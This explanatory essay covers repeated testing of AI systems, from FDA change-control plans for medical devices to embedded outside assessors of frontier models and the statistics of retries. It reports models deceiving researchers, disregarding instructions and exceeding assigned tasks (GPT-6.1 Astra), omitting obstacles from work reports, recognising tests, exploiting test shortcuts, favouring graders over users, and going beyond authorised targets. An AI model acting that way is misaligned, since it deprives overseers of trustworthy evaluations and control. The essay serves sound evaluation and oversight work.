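The policies also don't save test data, because they need new cases in every round. The simulation of steady decline used about 239,000 cases over 200 rounds. The policies can also fail when patients or medical practice change. In a simulation where the better of two versions kept changing over time, the stricter policy averaged about 69% on both measures, while the original model, never updated, averaged 71%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for policies that still control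 errors under such changes. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

### What the FDA asks for

These procedures are research proposals. In practice, the FDA can authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application, provided that the device remains safe and effective (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*). The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The FDA therefore reviews the plan, and the manufacturer tests each update.

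The FDA's 2024 version of this guidance recommends that the people who develop the system have no access to the test set. A manufacturer that plans to use the test set more than once should explain how it will stop developers from "learning substantial information about the test data set". The FDA leaves the choice of method to the manufacturer. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) says that the 2025 version still expects manufacturers to keep test sets separate.

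The 2024 version also recommends comparing each update with both the original device and the last modified one. As the table above shows, a manufacturer can still lose earlier gains under these two comparisons, though a plan can prevent that by requiring every update to be an improvement. In one of the FDA's made-up examples, a company retrains patient-monitoring software to reduce false alarms, and the software's sensitivity must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. Once the FDA clears a new application that includes the changes, the changed device can serve as the comparison for future applications.

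The FDA's advice is more specific for software that marks suspicious areas in medical images. In guidance from 2022, the FDA discourages manufacturers from testing new or modified algorithms on old test cases. Those that still want to reuse cases should:

- draw them at random from a larger database that keeps growing;
- retire cases from outdated equipment;
- set a small, fixed limit on how often they use each case;
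- let only summary results reach the developers;
- record every use of the data.

For studies in which clinicians use the software, FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) adds that each new study should have new readers.

Drawing each test at random from a larger database can greatly reduce the effect of earlier luck. If the database holds 5,000 cases and each test uses 1,000, two tests share about 200 cases on average. A change that gained 3 points by luck on the first test would keep only about 0.6 of those points on the second. *Recommendations for the creation of benchmark datasets for reproducible artificial intelligence* suggests using a different part of the data each time, or limiting the number of runs.

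The FDA also wants manufacturers to report results separately for reused and new cases. With 700 reused cases, 300 new ones and an accuracy of about 90%, the two scores would have to differ by more than about 4 percentage points to reveal overfitting.

### One manufacturer instead of many rivals

A device manufacturer, unlike the entrants on a shared leaderboard, usually tests its own product on its own data, so it learns nothing about its test cases from rivals' results. Its updates form a single series, so it is practical to count every test and hold the company to a plan written in advance. Successive versions are also likely to be more alike than competing products, and this similarity lets Feng and colleagues relax their tests.

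But the company that hides the test data also profits when an update passes. An outside organiser can refuse to reveal individual results to any contestant, whereas the FDA's separation between testers and developers has to work inside one company. The FDA also allows a manufacturer to rerun a test that failed for a reason unrelated to the plan. The manufacturer's staff initially decide whether a failure qualifies, and a record of every test would let an inspector see how often they had allowed a rerun.

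## Outside assessors of frontier models in 2026

Developers of *frontier models*, the most capable AI systems of their time, test their own products and profit when those products pass. In September 2026, several of them promised outside assessors nearly the same access that employees have, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). These *embedded assessors* work inside a company, where they can study unreleased models and internal records, and they publish their findings. The findings are human checks that few organisations can supply.

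The same organisations therefore examine competing companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. SecureBio, which specialises in biological misuse, works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, has sections on alignment tests by Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for example by staying within its assigned task and reporting its work honestly.

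Unlike the hospital group with its 1,000 diagnoses, an assessor can write new tests for each model. But expert time is scarce, and a company that works with the same assessor for years may learn what kinds of tests to expect.

### Who sees what, and who may publish it

Anthropic has given a METR team employee-like access, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

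METR freely published its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can see how much is missing but can't check the reasoning themselves.

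OpenAI named four assessors a month after Anthropic's announcement, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments differ:

- Apollo Research will check whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety.
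- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests to see how well they capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month programme with OpenAI, carried out by a team of six from Apollo. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms and welcomes the programme, but argues that it falls short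 of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models, selected alignment tests and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. It acknowledges that this isn't comparable to an employee's access. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace.

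Critics quoted in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on its approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

These limits affect how well an assessor can judge a reused test. An assessor who sees only the finished model can't easily tell whether its developer trained it on scenarios resembling the test, or how many earlier versions failed. Apollo will have selected training data, test results and *checkpoints* (versions of a model saved during training), so it can check both more easily.

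### From GPT-6.1 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). The company had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that, in internal tests, the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

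A company makes an adaptive query when its model fails a test and it changes the model and tries again. But an assessor can't tell from the order of events whether OpenAI fixed the problem or fitted the new model to the tests. The assessor would also need to know what OpenAI changed, whether training included scenarios like those GPT-6.1 failed, and how GPT-6.2 did on tests that weren't used in its development.

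The published results are mixed. According to the highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. These regressions are weak evidence that OpenAI had not fitted the model closely to the tests. A company that had done so would probably have had fewer regressions to report, but a model can be fitted to some tests and still do badly on others. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show how much GPT-6.2 improved on the model OpenAI had shelved.

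Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is more pessimistic. He expects alignment tests to become more misleading and models to become harder to control, so he takes unchanged scores as a sign that developers are falling behind.

### Seven attempts at one test

Repeated testing carries a risk even when every test is new. Suppose an assessor puts a model through 100 independent scenarios and passes it only if it behaves well in all of them. A model that misbehaves in 2.3% of such scenarios is unacceptable, but it has a chance of 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 10%, of passing. If a developer submits seven models of this quality, each tested on 100 new scenarios, the chance that at least one passes is

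$$1-0.9^7\approx 0.52$$

The model that passes is no better than the other six. This is best-of-N selection, except that the model is chosen for passing rather than for having the highest score. The calculation already assumes new scenarios, so using them can't prevent this, and the assessor has to count the attempts.

To keep the overall risk at 10% for seven attempts, each test can pass such a model at most 1.5% of the time. That requires about 181 scenarios per test instead of 100. The stricter test also rejects more good models. A model that misbehaves in only 0.2% of scenarios would pass 70% of the time, compared with 82% before. Medical regulators face the same trade-off when they divide a fixed risk of error among successive updates.

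Feedback between attempts can raise the risk much further. On average, the unacceptable model fails two or three of the 100 scenarios. If the assessor reports which ones and then reuses the same 100, the developer can train the model to behave well in those few and pass the next test. The model may still misbehave in about 2.3% of other scenarios.

General hints can also help a developer pass new scenarios. For example, the developer might learn what the test environment usually looks like and train the model to be careful there. If this raises the chance of passing by five percentage points per attempt, from 10% on the first to 40% on the seventh, the chance of passing at least once is 87%, compared with 52% if it stayed at 10% on every attempt.

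### Keeping a record of failures

A public record of attempts would let readers judge how strong the evidence from a pass is. Suppose half of the models that developers submit are unacceptable, as defined above, and the other half misbehave in only 0.2% of scenarios. A model that passes its first test of 100 scenarios then has an 11% chance of being unacceptable. If it had failed an earlier test on a different set of 100, and the developer had changed nothing important in between, the chance would be 37%. With two such failures before the pass, it would be 75%.

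A real improvement between attempts would lower these figures, so the record should include both the result and what the developer changed. It should also note whether the scenarios were new and what the assessor told the developer about earlier failures.

The record must include models that the public never sees, but OpenAI's agreement with Transluce bars Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models. If one of these failed and OpenAI shelved it, Transluce's public report would omit the failure but could include a released model's later success. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will still receive the complete findings. GPT-6.1 Astra's failure is public only because OpenAI chose to confirm it.

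METR (2026) showed how an assessor can give feedback while keeping its first result public. It reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, then reviewed the changes Anthropic was expected to make. METR published both versions of its review and recommended reading the original. Each version has an appendix listing the differences, so readers can see which criticisms Anthropic responded to.

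Assessors can also compare several stages of the same model. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo looked at pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol, a July 2026 model, as well as other recent OpenAI models. If dangerous behaviour disappears from one checkpoint to the next, an assessor with access to the training data can check what caused the change.

### The case for detailed feedback

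Pass-or-fail answers would reveal less about a test but make faults much harder to fix. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows how details can help a developer. One of its tests measures whether an agent will help someone get past companies' checks on synthetic DNA orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused every such request even with the external filters turned off, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested this way refused only 2.1%.

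SecureBio received the model on 26 October, reported preliminary findings four days later and got an updated version on 6 November. The updated version refused 100% of the requests, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Versions with all the usual filters had refused every request throughout, so a test of the normal product would not have revealed the fault. The fault still mattered because attackers may get around the filters and OpenAI may turn them off for trusted users.

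OpenAI could hardly have fixed this so quickly if SecureBio had reported only that the model failed. The rise from 2.1% to 100% is far too large to be luck. But SecureBio measured it with the same benchmark that had exposed the fault, so the result alone can't show whether the model now also refuses similar requests outside the benchmark. OpenAI plausibly restored a general safeguard, since earlier models had refused everything without any such report.

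An assessor can give detailed feedback and still keep a reliable test by dividing the scenarios in advance. Suppose she has 200, discusses the failures on 100 of them with the developer, and keeps the other 100 secret. If the developer fixes only the cases discussed, the model still misbehaves in about 2.3% of the secret scenarios and has a 10% chance of passing. If the developer removes the underlying cause and the rate falls to 0.2%, its chance of passing rises to 82%.

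Developers also want time to act on what they learn. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September 2026, include time to fix problems before the assessors publish. This delay can protect the public if a finding would help attackers. The record can still be honest as long as the final report gives both the original result and the result after the fix, as SecureBio's does.

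### Measured errors, and models that recognise tests

Assessors have measured some large errors in test results that repeated testing did not cause. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take humans. For GPT-5.4, the first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from shortcuts that exploited the test, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses this example to argue that people should inspect the model's work and not rely on the score alone. A new set of tasks with the same weaknesses would probably have produced a similar error.

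SecureBio's results on virology questions are more reassuring. The first version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the established test and about the same on an updated one designed to be harder to solve with shortcuts. The older score therefore doesn't seem to depend much on shortcuts, unless the new questions were also easier. The questions tested knowledge, so the result is only weak evidence about alignment tests.

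A model may behave well in an alignment test because it recognises the test. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on purpose by making it appear that high scores could lead OpenAI to block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly. But in 52% of these cases, and in none of the comparison cases, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test. New but similar scenarios might prompt the same suspicion, so new test items alone would not solve the problem.

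In earlier work with OpenAI, Apollo Research found that during reinforcement learning, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for. This risk is related to adaptive overfitting but closer to proxy overoptimization. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists models' awareness of tests among the reasons for examining how a company trains and uses its models, as well as the finished product.

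Real incidents can supply test scenarios that developers had not anticipated. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A fall that large can't be due to chance in a test of any reasonable size. How far it carries over to other situations depends on whether OpenAI used the test, or similar scenarios, while developing the new model. Even within the test, the true rate may not be zero, since 100 independent trials without a failure are compatible with a rate of up to 3%.

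### Rules for unseen tests and retries

OpenAI's playbook recommends that assessors prefer private or newly written tasks and check whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. It also recommends reporting the number of attempts and retries. This covers the tries a model gets at a task, which are part of the test's budget, but not how many earlier models had failed. The playbook does not specify how outsiders should test for misalignment, the kind of fault that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

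Companies could add rules on retesting to the documents they already write for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, describes how the company assesses and reduces serious risks, and is designed to meet legal requirements including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. A rule against training on test items would address contamination but still allow a company to submit one model after another until one passed. To limit that risk, the company would also have to commit in advance to a fixed number of attempts or to a stricter standard after each failure.
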